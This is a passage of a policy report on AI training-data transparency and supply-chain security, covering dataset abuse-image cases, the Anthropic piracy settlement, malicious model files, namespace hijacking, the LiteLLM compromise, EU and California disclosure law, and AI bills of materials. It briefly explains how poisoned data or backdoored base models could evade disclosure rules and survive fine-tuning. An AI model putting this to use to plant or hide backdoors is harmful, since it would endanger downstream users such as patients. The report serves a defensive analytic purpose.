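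However, outsiders could find the problem only because the index was open, as Thiel told Hendrix. Even then it took a while, and people had been mentioning inappropriate images in the dataset before anyone counted them. LAION also complains that it learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months.

Openness also helped people identify which models to worry about, but it did little to get those models withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, until the company Runway removed it in August 2024. A researcher had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still there, but Runway said the removal was planned.

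It is also unclear how much of the material each model was trained on. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models had been trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the entries rated unsafe. Stability AI and Thiel may have been referring to different versions of the model, and a record of which entries each version used would have settled the matter. That record would not have shown how much the abuse images contributed to the models' ability to produce such pictures, which Thiel attributed to a combination of factors, including ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adults having sex.

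The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* later reported that NudeNet, a smaller open dataset that researchers use to build tools for detecting explicit pictures, also contained child sexual abuse images. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported that the dataset had more than 700,000 images, of which more than 120 showed known victims, and that more than 250 academic works had cited or used it.

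### Abuse images in Amazon's closed dataset

Amazon found similar material in training data that nobody outside the company could inspect. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025. The company had removed the images before training but did not tell NCMEC where they came from. An NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable", because without a source nobody could get the images taken down or look for whoever posted them. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.1 million of these reports from Amazon, and just over 12,000 reports of abuse images in training data from everyone else.

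In January 2026 Amazon said that it lacked the necessary details because of how it had sourced the data. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel. By April, however, Amazon (2026) had replied to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley that human review had found 99.6% of its 1,098,047 reports to be false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases. It said it had retracted the rest and given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed cases.

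Amazon therefore had, or could recover, at least some of the addresses. If it had sent them with the original reports, investigators could have started months earlier. The addresses are level 1b information, but they were useful only to NCMEC and the police, and publishing them would have been harmful. A public summary naming "the public web" as a source would have made no difference. Outsiders also can't repeat Amazon's count the way LAION repeated Thiel's, so the company's statement is the only evidence for the figure of 4,376.

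### Pirated books and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic's partial disclosure of its training data led to the largest copyright recovery on record. According to DailyAI's *Authors sue Anthropic for using pirated books to train Claude*, Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had used the Pile to train its Claude models. The Pile contained Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, and EleutherAI, the nonprofit that hosted the Pile, had openly explained why it included them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Hit With Copyright Suit From Authors Over Flagship AI* (2024) reported that three authors whose books were in the collection sued in August. A court entry in Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* shows that they based their Books3 allegations on "public reporting".

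The lawsuit then revealed much more, because Anthropic had to hand over internal documents. Judge William Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that an Anthropic cofounder had downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen that June. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Its chief executive had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully. Starting in 2024, Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books instead.

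Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files and pay $1.5 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) puts at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. Anthropic was sued because it acknowledged using the Pile, but the settlement covers books from two other collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror.

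An accurate list of the training data for each commercial model might still have omitted both collections, which together held seven million pirated books. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval*, a notice from the authors' lawyers, reports that Anthropic certified that it had used neither collection in any commercial model. Alsup found that the company had trained some models on parts of both, which is consistent with that certification if those models never went on sale. To cover such collections, a disclosure rule would have to require developers to report what they acquired and how, whether or not they trained on it.

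Even the court had trouble getting details. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, then withdrew it, and Judge Alsup held the resulting gaps against the company. A duty to publish sources seems likely to deter some piracy, because few executives would download a pirate library knowing that their company must soon name it. Nobody can know whether such a duty would have made Anthropic license books in 2021.

 

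Without a duty to disclose training data, developers have an incentive not to name their sources. Anthropic's acknowledgement that it trained on the Pile gave the plaintiffs their starting point, and other developers could reasonably conclude that naming sources invites lawsuits.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval to the settlement in July 2026, after rightsholders had filed claims for 440,490 of the listed works. Two law firms' groups then appealed over fees. A class member also filed a notice of appeal, objecting among other things to the exclusion of books without registered copyrights. A group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own lawsuits.

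### Model files that run code

Datasets can cause legal and ethical problems, while a model file can run malicious code on the computer that loads it. Researchers reported malicious files on Hugging Face in 2024 and again in 2025. The weakness is in pickle, Python's usual method for saving models, which stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of those instructions call functions, which normally do things like recreate a table of weights. An attacker can substitute a function that runs a system command as soon as the file is loaded, before anyone uses the model.

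The safetensors format avoids this because it stores the weights as plain data and has no way to call functions. Hive Security advises extra scrutiny for any model without a safetensors version. If the triage vendor must use an older file, it can tell PyTorch, a common library for running models, to load only the weights.

Better documentation would do little here, since an attacker can write a convincing model card. The vendor can check the file format and refuse risky formats. This protects its computers, but patients could still be harmed because a safetensors file can contain the weights of a model with a backdoor.

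### Abandoned model names

A vendor that picks a trustworthy model may still receive a malicious one if the model's author has deleted their account. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's username and the model's name. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, someone else can register the deleted account's username, recreate the old path and upload a malicious model there. Any program that fetches the model by name will then download the attacker's version.

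*Model Namespace Reuse*, published in September 2025 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this can happen with both deleted and transferred models. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the team showed the method working against products from both companies. The researchers warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Their demonstration doesn't show that criminals have used the method.

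A more precise disclosure would have prevented the substitution. If the triage vendor's records gave only the base model's name, they would still look correct after an attacker took over that name. If the records also gave the file's hash, the vendor's software could check it with very little computation and reject the new file.

### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository from which Python users install packages. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) records that the code stole credentials and opened a backdoor that gave attackers a way into victims' systems. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI*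 (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had begun five days earlier with Trivy, a tool for scanning software for security flaws.

The second version contained a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. A bug made the code keep starting new processes until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, whose staff investigated. According to the timeline in Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, they discovered the compromise 69 minutes after the first malicious upload.

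*The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 95 million times a month. That averages about 150,000 downloads in 69 minutes, though many of those would have been of an older, safe version. Without the bug, the attackers might have had much longer.

An up-to-date software bill of materials would have listed LiteLLM and its version, which would have helped every user work out afterwards whether to replace its keys. It would not have stopped anyone from installing the bad versions. Without one, the triage vendor might not even know that it uses LiteLLM, because installing one package often brings in others automatically.

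Before the crash, anyone could also have noticed that neither malicious version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository, because the attackers had uploaded both directly through a maintainer's hijacked account. If users' software had refused packages without an attestation tying them to their source code, it could have blocked both versions automatically.

### Cursor's unnamed base model

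In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company about them. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

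By that measure, Cursor's training used about three times as much computing as the base model's. This is good evidence that Cursor did more than relabel Kimi, but the share of computing is a poor guide for customers to what Composer 2 inherited. Tice and colleagues found that differences from early training shrank but persisted after identical later training. Nobody has shown how far that result applies to a model with as much further training as Composer 2.

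Better disclosure would have prevented this incident entirely, because the incident was the failure to name the base model. One sentence at launch naming Kimi K2.5 would have let customers reuse existing tests of it and apply any rules they had about suppliers. Customers would also have known to check Composer 2 if someone later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. The name remains useful, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 has the same base.

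Users discovered the connection only because traces of the name remained. If a company removed those traces, outsiders would have to rely on technical tests of lineage, which take more work and are harder to interpret than a name.

### Incidents that nobody notices

Several of these discoveries depended on luck. The LiteLLM attackers made a programming mistake, Cursor left traces of its base model where users could see them, and a frustrated outsider found a team that already had access to PhotoDNA. More careful attackers and companies would have left less evidence. Disclosure can also take years. Alsup's account of the LibGen download appeared four years after the download, in a lawsuit that initially concerned a different collection.

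Known cases also come disproportionately from material that outsiders can inspect. Suppose outsiders discover half of the serious problems in open datasets but only one in fifty of those in closed datasets. Equal numbers of known cases would then mean that closed datasets had 25 times as many serious problems. These rates are hypothetical and the real ones are unknown, so one cannot conclude from LAION-5B and NudeNet that open datasets have more serious problems than closed ones.

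Even within a single case, counts can be far too low or far too high. LAION's search more than doubled Thiel's count of 1,008, while Amazon's review cut more than a million reports to 4,376. Estimating how often such incidents occur would require inspecting a random sample of datasets, model files and products, including closed ones, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

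## Laws that require training data to be disclosed

Several of these problems came to light through luck or a lawsuit, and developers that voluntarily disclose their sources may get sued. The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, and California's AB 2013 requires something similar of anyone who offers generative AI to Californians. Lawmakers wrote both laws mainly with copyright, privacy and consumers in mind, so any safety benefit is largely a by-product.

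### The EU's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turned these phrases into a three-part form. Developers, including those who release open-weight models, must fill it in and cover every stage of training.

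If the base-model developer in the hospital's chain offers its model in the EU, it identifies itself, the model and any general-purpose model that it modified in part one. It also describes the kinds of content and the languages in the data, gives the date of the newest data, and ticks a box for the total size. For text, the boxes are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. For images, the cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion. These bands are so wide that all 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained would fall in the middle one for text, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest ones typically did.

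Part two lists the sources, and the amount of detail depends on the kind of source.

| Kind of source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl snapshots | The name of, and a link to, each dataset that makes up over 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and of what type |
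| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled itself | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the dates; a description of the sites; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | The general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
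| Anything else, such as scanned books or paid human labelling | A description |

The developer doesn't have to reveal how much of the training data came from each source.

Because of the 3% threshold, no developer has to name more than 33 public text datasets. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave any dataset under 300 billion tokens unnamed. Books3, the pirated collection that led to the Anthropic lawsuit, would fall below that size even if its 196,640 books averaged a million tokens each. A developer that used the whole Pile would have to count it as one dataset, since the Commission forbids splitting datasets to stay under the threshold.

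The domain list discloses more, but it favours owners of large sites. In a hypothetical crawl of a million domains, where the amount of text from each is inversely proportional to its rank, the top 10% of domains would supply about 84% of the text. Small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, and in this example 1,000 domains would supply about 52%. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders who ask about unlisted domains.

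A developer can also avoid the domain list by using pages that someone else crawled. If it downloads pages from Common Crawl, it only has to name Common Crawl, link to it and describe its general approach to selecting pages. A developer that collected the same pages with its own crawler would have to list the domains. The hospital's base-model developer used Common Crawl, so the hospital would still know little about which pages were used.

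The hospital would learn even less about licensed data. The European Commission reasons that rightsholders who signed a licence already know about it. That reasoning works for copyright, but the hospital signed no licence, so it would learn only that licensed text exists.

The entry on synthetic data is the most useful to the hospital. If the closed model is on the market, the base-model developer must name it and link to its summary. But if the developer instead downloaded a dataset of the closed model's answers that someone else had compiled and made public, it counts as a public dataset on the form. If that dataset is under the 3% threshold, the developer need not name it or the model that generated it. This gap is substantial because datasets used for distillation are often tiny compared with a web crawl.

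In part three, on data processing, the developer describes how it respected opt-outs, which let copyright owners in the EU forbid the mining of their work. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, for instance with keyword lists or classifiers, but can keep the details of its internal practices secret. LAION could have filled in the field on illegal content truthfully and satisfactorily, because Thiel's complaint was that LAION had chosen the wrong keywords, and the form does not require developers to list them.

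The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent requests for information that month. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps in their summaries if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. A developer that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

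The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and can order corrections. It will not check whether individual works were used to train the model. If a developer left out a pirate library, the form could still look complete, and the AI Office would need some other reason to suspect an omission. The form also covers only content used in training, so a company that downloaded millions of pirated books but never trained on them would not have to report them.

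### AB 2013 and how it shrank

California's enacted statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites but provides no official form for it. The law applies to generative AI released since 1 January 2022, whether free or paid, and the first summaries were due on 1 January 2026. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, as well as defence systems available only to the federal government.

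The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of people
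9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used each dataset
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of these requirements begin with "whether", so a yes or no might almost be enough to answer them. Others could produce useful answers, depending on how finely a developer chooses to divide its datasets.

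California's law covers some companies that the EU rule probably misses. The triage vendor fine-tunes a model for one job, so it probably doesn't count as the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU. In California, fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance makes the vendor a developer, so it would have to describe its triage notes. But the statute only covers systems for "members of the public", a term that excludes a hospital's medical staff. The vendor must provide a summary if patients type their symptoms into the assistant, but may not have to if only doctors and nurses use it.

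Earlier versions of the bill required more. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), as Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin introduced it in January 2024, covered all AI systems and required a description of each dataset. By June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the list of topics had grown to twelve, but the bill required "a high-level summary" instead of a description of each dataset. The final version narrowed several topics.

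| | January 2024 | June 2024 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | All AI | Generative AI |
| Basic duty | A description of each dataset | A high-level summary of the datasets | A high-level summary of the datasets |
| What the data contains | A definition of each category | Definitions, formats and sample values | Types of labels, or general characteristics if unlabelled |
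| Cleaning and processing | Nothing | A description, with the purpose | Whether there was any, with the purpose |
| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First |

Sample values are probably the biggest loss for safety. With even a handful, a reader might have been able to tell Tice and colleagues' stories of well-behaved AI systems from their stories of badly behaved ones. The general characteristic "fictional text about AI systems" would be accurate for both. The description of cleaning mattered too, because a buyer might have learned from it how a developer filtered its data, and not just that the developer had filtered it.

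The law firm ECJ reads the move to a high-level summary as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be proprietary. It also says that lumping all datasets together would arguably defeat the law's purpose. For example, a bare list of sources might not show who supplied which dataset.

Irwin said the bill aimed to increase consumer confidence by letting people use the summaries to compare products, decide whether to trust them or make up for their weaknesses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also cited bias, false outputs, privacy and copyright as reasons for the bill. A business coalition including TechNet wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems, while the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that the bill would expose business strategies. Chamber of Progress also objected that the words "but not be limited to" before the list of topics left companies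 unsure what to publish.

The law did not resolve that uncertainty. It has no exemption for trade secrets and names neither an enforcer nor a penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries (Hattingh, 2026).

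### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. The next day it published a short disclosure of its own, which it said gave away no trade secrets. In January it asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

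xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without the compensation that the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use. Under Californian and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them meet this definition. It argues that a model trained on sources that rivals lack can do things theirs can't, so a rival that learned of those sources would acquire them, and that publication permanently destroys a secret.

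xAI adds that it began investing in its data in early 2023, before the bill existed, and expected the law to protect its secrets. This is a better argument for some of its models than for others. It released Grok-1 in November 2023, but Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013. xAI relies heavily on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data that companies submitted to a regulator. There the Court recognised a possible taking only for data submitted while the law had promised confidentiality.

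The compelled-speech argument is based on the rule that the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about facts. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI says the law would fail this test because consumers care about how well a model performs, and only competitors could use details about its data. It also argues that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour some viewpoints over others.

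Finally, xAI argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague. The statute defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", and a developer can't tell whether its summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

The state answered that AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state later told the appeals court that the summaries contain facts that help people choose between products, and called this "classic commercial speech". Courts give the government more freedom to regulate commercial speech than most other speech.

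Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had argued largely in hypotheticals. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and its complaint acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bernal also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout the complaint without apparent difficulty.

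xAI came closest on compelled speech. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He rejected the claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he thought the evidence was too thin to settle whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. An injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

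xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. It's a hard question to answer from a statute with an open-ended list. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. This appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a victory for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

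Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court applies strict scrutiny and finds that AB 2013 fails it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, has filed a brief asking the court to apply a more relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The brief, summarised in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also argues that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI unduly.

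A recent climate case suggests that the Ninth Circuit might allow some of a law's disclosure requirements and block others. On 9 November, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that the parties had argued about compelled speech, among other issues. The court could conceivably let California require xAI to disclose whether a dataset contains personal information, but not where xAI got the dataset.

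### How much the summaries would give away

xAI's worry is reasonable for some details. In its complaint, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes it, xAI predicted that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire any important dataset that it learned xAI was using. This seems plausible for an obscure archive of legal briefs. It is much less plausible for "publicly available web pages", which every competitor already uses.

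The objection gets stronger as the summary gets more specific, and AB 2013 doesn't say how specific a summary has to be. California can therefore call the law harmless while xAI calls it ruinous. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls it "modest on its face", which seems right if California accepts summaries like those developers have already published. The Commission addressed this problem by fixing the level of detail for each kind of source. Its form never requires the proportions of the data mix, the names of licensed datasets or the details of filters, which are probably what competitors would most like to know.

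The EU rule also weakens xAI's case somewhat, because information that a company has to publish in Europe can't remain a trade secret in California. For new models on the European market, that information already includes the names of large public datasets and the most heavily crawled domains.

xAI's claim that performance is all consumers need to know is the weakest part of its argument. Good scores can hide problems such as the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' medical models. Some customers also have legal duties of their own. Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?*, by supporters of the law who filed a brief in the case, points out that employers who use AI hiring tools can't judge their legal exposure without some information about the training data. xAI is right, though, that most individual consumers would get little from the summaries directly.

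Missing records, like trade secrecy, can limit how much a law can demand. California's legislature has also been considering AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an article reporting that many companies don't document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material in it. A duty to publish even a rough summary removes some of the advantage companies gain by not examining their data.

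### Japan and China

Japan issued a code on disclosing training data in August 2026, but it is not binding, so developers that want to withhold this information can ignore it.

China's rules are binding but mostly require disclosure to the state. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to use lawful sources and to explain the origin, size and types of their training data to regulators during inspections. Under a national standard on AI security, providers should sample each source and reject it if it contains too much illegal or harmful material, including political content that the government forbids. Unlike the AI Office, Chinese regulators can therefore look for evidence that someone examined the data itself.

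Reporting to a regulator largely avoids xAI's objection, because competitors never see the answers. But hospitals, journalists and researchers don't see them either, which makes it harder for them to find problems the developer missed, as outsiders did when they found abuse images in LAION-5B.

### The fields that help with safety

The European Commission gives five reasons for its summary: enforcing copyright and other intellectual property rights, protecting personal data, helping downstream companies judge the diversity of the data, supporting research, and making markets more competitive. These reasons relate to safety mainly through research, where the Commission mentions the risks and harms of training data, and through the removal of illegal content. The Commission asks about distillation for reasons of competition, but the names of parent models are probably the most useful information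 in the form for safety.

Those names would help testers look for inherited behaviour. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and was on the EU market, the form's field for modified models would also have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 at launch. AB 2013 is much weaker here, because a developer can answer its question about synthetic data without naming the model that produced the data.

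Both laws offer some help in investigating poisoned data because they require developers to disclose sources and some collection dates. But the hospital could not use these disclosures to rule out many models. An attacker can plant poisoned data on a small website, which would probably be outside the top 10% of domains, or in a small public dataset that the developer need not name.

California's wording covers filtering for dangerous knowledge slightly better than the EU's. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed were legal, so the EU field on illegal content doesn't cover that kind of filtering. California requires developers to give the purpose of any data cleaning, and "to remove information useful for making weapons" would count. But developers would not have to describe the filter or show that it worked, so outsiders could not check the claim.

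Neither law requires a developer to report how much its training data overlaps with the tests it cites. California's law comes close because it defines training to include testing and validation, so the summary should also cover test sets. But a developer can still describe all of its datasets together, which would not show readers whether the same questions appeared in both the training data and the test sets.

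The required fields also don't cover who could alter the training data or the finished weights, and they don't include a hash that links the summary to a particular file. If someone replaced the hospital's base model with a tampered copy, the published summary would stay the same.

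## Bills of materials for AI systems

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models and datasets. It can connect a description of training data to a particular model file, a link that both laws leave out.

### Looking up a faulty component

In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a library that programs use to keep logs. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the library as a hidden dependency. Many organisations therefore had the flaw without choosing to use the library.

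With an SBOM, a company can search for such a library in minutes. Each entry has a machine-readable identifier, such as a Package-URL, which combines a package's name, version and place of origin. When someone reports a flaw, software checks the buyer's inventories for the affected versions. The supplier can then issue an advisory stating whether its product is at risk, since a program may include a faulty library without using the faulty part. CISA wants inventories to include indirect dependencies, so that a buyer can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect it.

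This works because everyone who has a given version of a library has the same code, and therefore the same flaw. A version number can identify a model's weights just as precisely, but nobody can use it to look up how the model will behave. An engineer can point to the faulty lines in a logging library, but nobody can reliably find a backdoor by reading billions of weights.

Fine-tuning makes the lookup even harder. Suppose someone discovers a backdoor in the hospital's base model. The vendor's fine-tuned version has different weights, a different hash and its own version number. The backdoor may have survived the extra training. With a record of the base model, the vendor would know to test its own version, which is easy once the trigger is public.

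Inventories still work as usual for the software around a model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that lists the components of an AI workflow and checks them against two public vulnerability databases. The paper reports a precision of 96.2% for the matches in a test on a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated research environment. However, the pipeline looks up only software packages. It records a hash of the model itself, but has no database to check for whether that model makes dangerous predictions.

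### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" in May 2026. There are 50 fields in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself, including its author, date, software tool and digital signature |
| System | 9 | The whole product, its components, how data moves between them and what happens to users' data |
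| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods, licence and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and a link to known vulnerabilities |
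| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

Lineage belongs under "Model description", along with capabilities and limitations, and the guidance says it should cover models used for fine-tuning or distillation. Because this is a free-text field, a developer could write something as vague as "trained partly on outputs from leading models". A field in the metadata cluster records that one component is "largely derived" from another, which lets software follow the chain more reliably. The vendor's model clearly derives from its base model in this sense, but whether a model is "largely derived" from one that supplied some of its training text is debatable.

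The model's hash is computed from the weights or the model file, and a second field names the algorithm used, so that anyone with the file can repeat the calculation. If the inventory's author has no access to the file, the entry should be "unknown". A dataset's hash is useful to fewer people, because checking it requires the dataset. A court or auditor that later obtained the dataset could still use the hash to confirm that it was the one the developer had listed, though not that the developer had trained on it.

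For a dataset's origin, the guidance calls for a record of who contributed the data, how they collected it (by crawling the web or buying it, for example), and how they processed and labelled it. For synthetic data, it calls for a record of how the data was produced. This information is useful, but the datasets cluster has no field for dates, although the system, the models and the inventory each have one. An investigator who learns that someone tampered with a public dataset in a particular month would have to use the dataset's hash or identifier to work out its version.

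The whole list is voluntary. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, describes the list as what one can reasonably expect from such an inventory. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm note, contrasts the list with the EU AI Act's binding duties, some of which an inventory could help companies meet. The working group warns that an inventory alone will not secure a supply chain and that users need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

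### How the general software list fits in

CISA and its partners published the updated minimum elements for all software two months later, in July 2026. That list has 17 fields, ten of them new since 2021, including hashes, licences and the author's signature. All 17 have close counterparts in the G7 list. The July document adds nothing specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance. The G7 says its elements supplement the general ones. An AI product's inventory should therefore follow both lists.

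A vendor that followed only the general list could name every Python package correctly but leave out much of what matters about its model, including nearly everything about where it came from. CISA allows an inventory to omit files that aren't code, and a safetensors file arguably isn't code. CISA also defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. The hospital's assistant can operate without the closed model, so the closed model wouldn't count as a dependency, even though the base model was trained on the closed model's answers.

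The July list has one advantage over the G7's. It asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, and it says buyers may treat an inventory as incomplete if its author withholds essential details. The G7 guidance tells authors to mark some missing entries as unknown but has no equivalent for withheld ones.

Both lists are harder to apply to an online service than to a downloaded program. CISA notes that online services change so often that producing a new inventory for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. The hospital uses the assistant over the internet, so an inventory that was accurate when it signed the contract might be out of date a week later.

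### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 and CISA say what an inventory should contain, and two open formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, specify how to write it down so that different companies' software can read it. SPDX appeared in 2011, when companies mainly wanted to track the licences of code they reused. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, released CycloneDX in 2018 to help people trace vulnerabilities. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format.

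CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in June 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. A CycloneDX file lists components, which can now include machine-learning models. Each model can have its own model card, with fields for its task, architecture, datasets, performance and intended uses.

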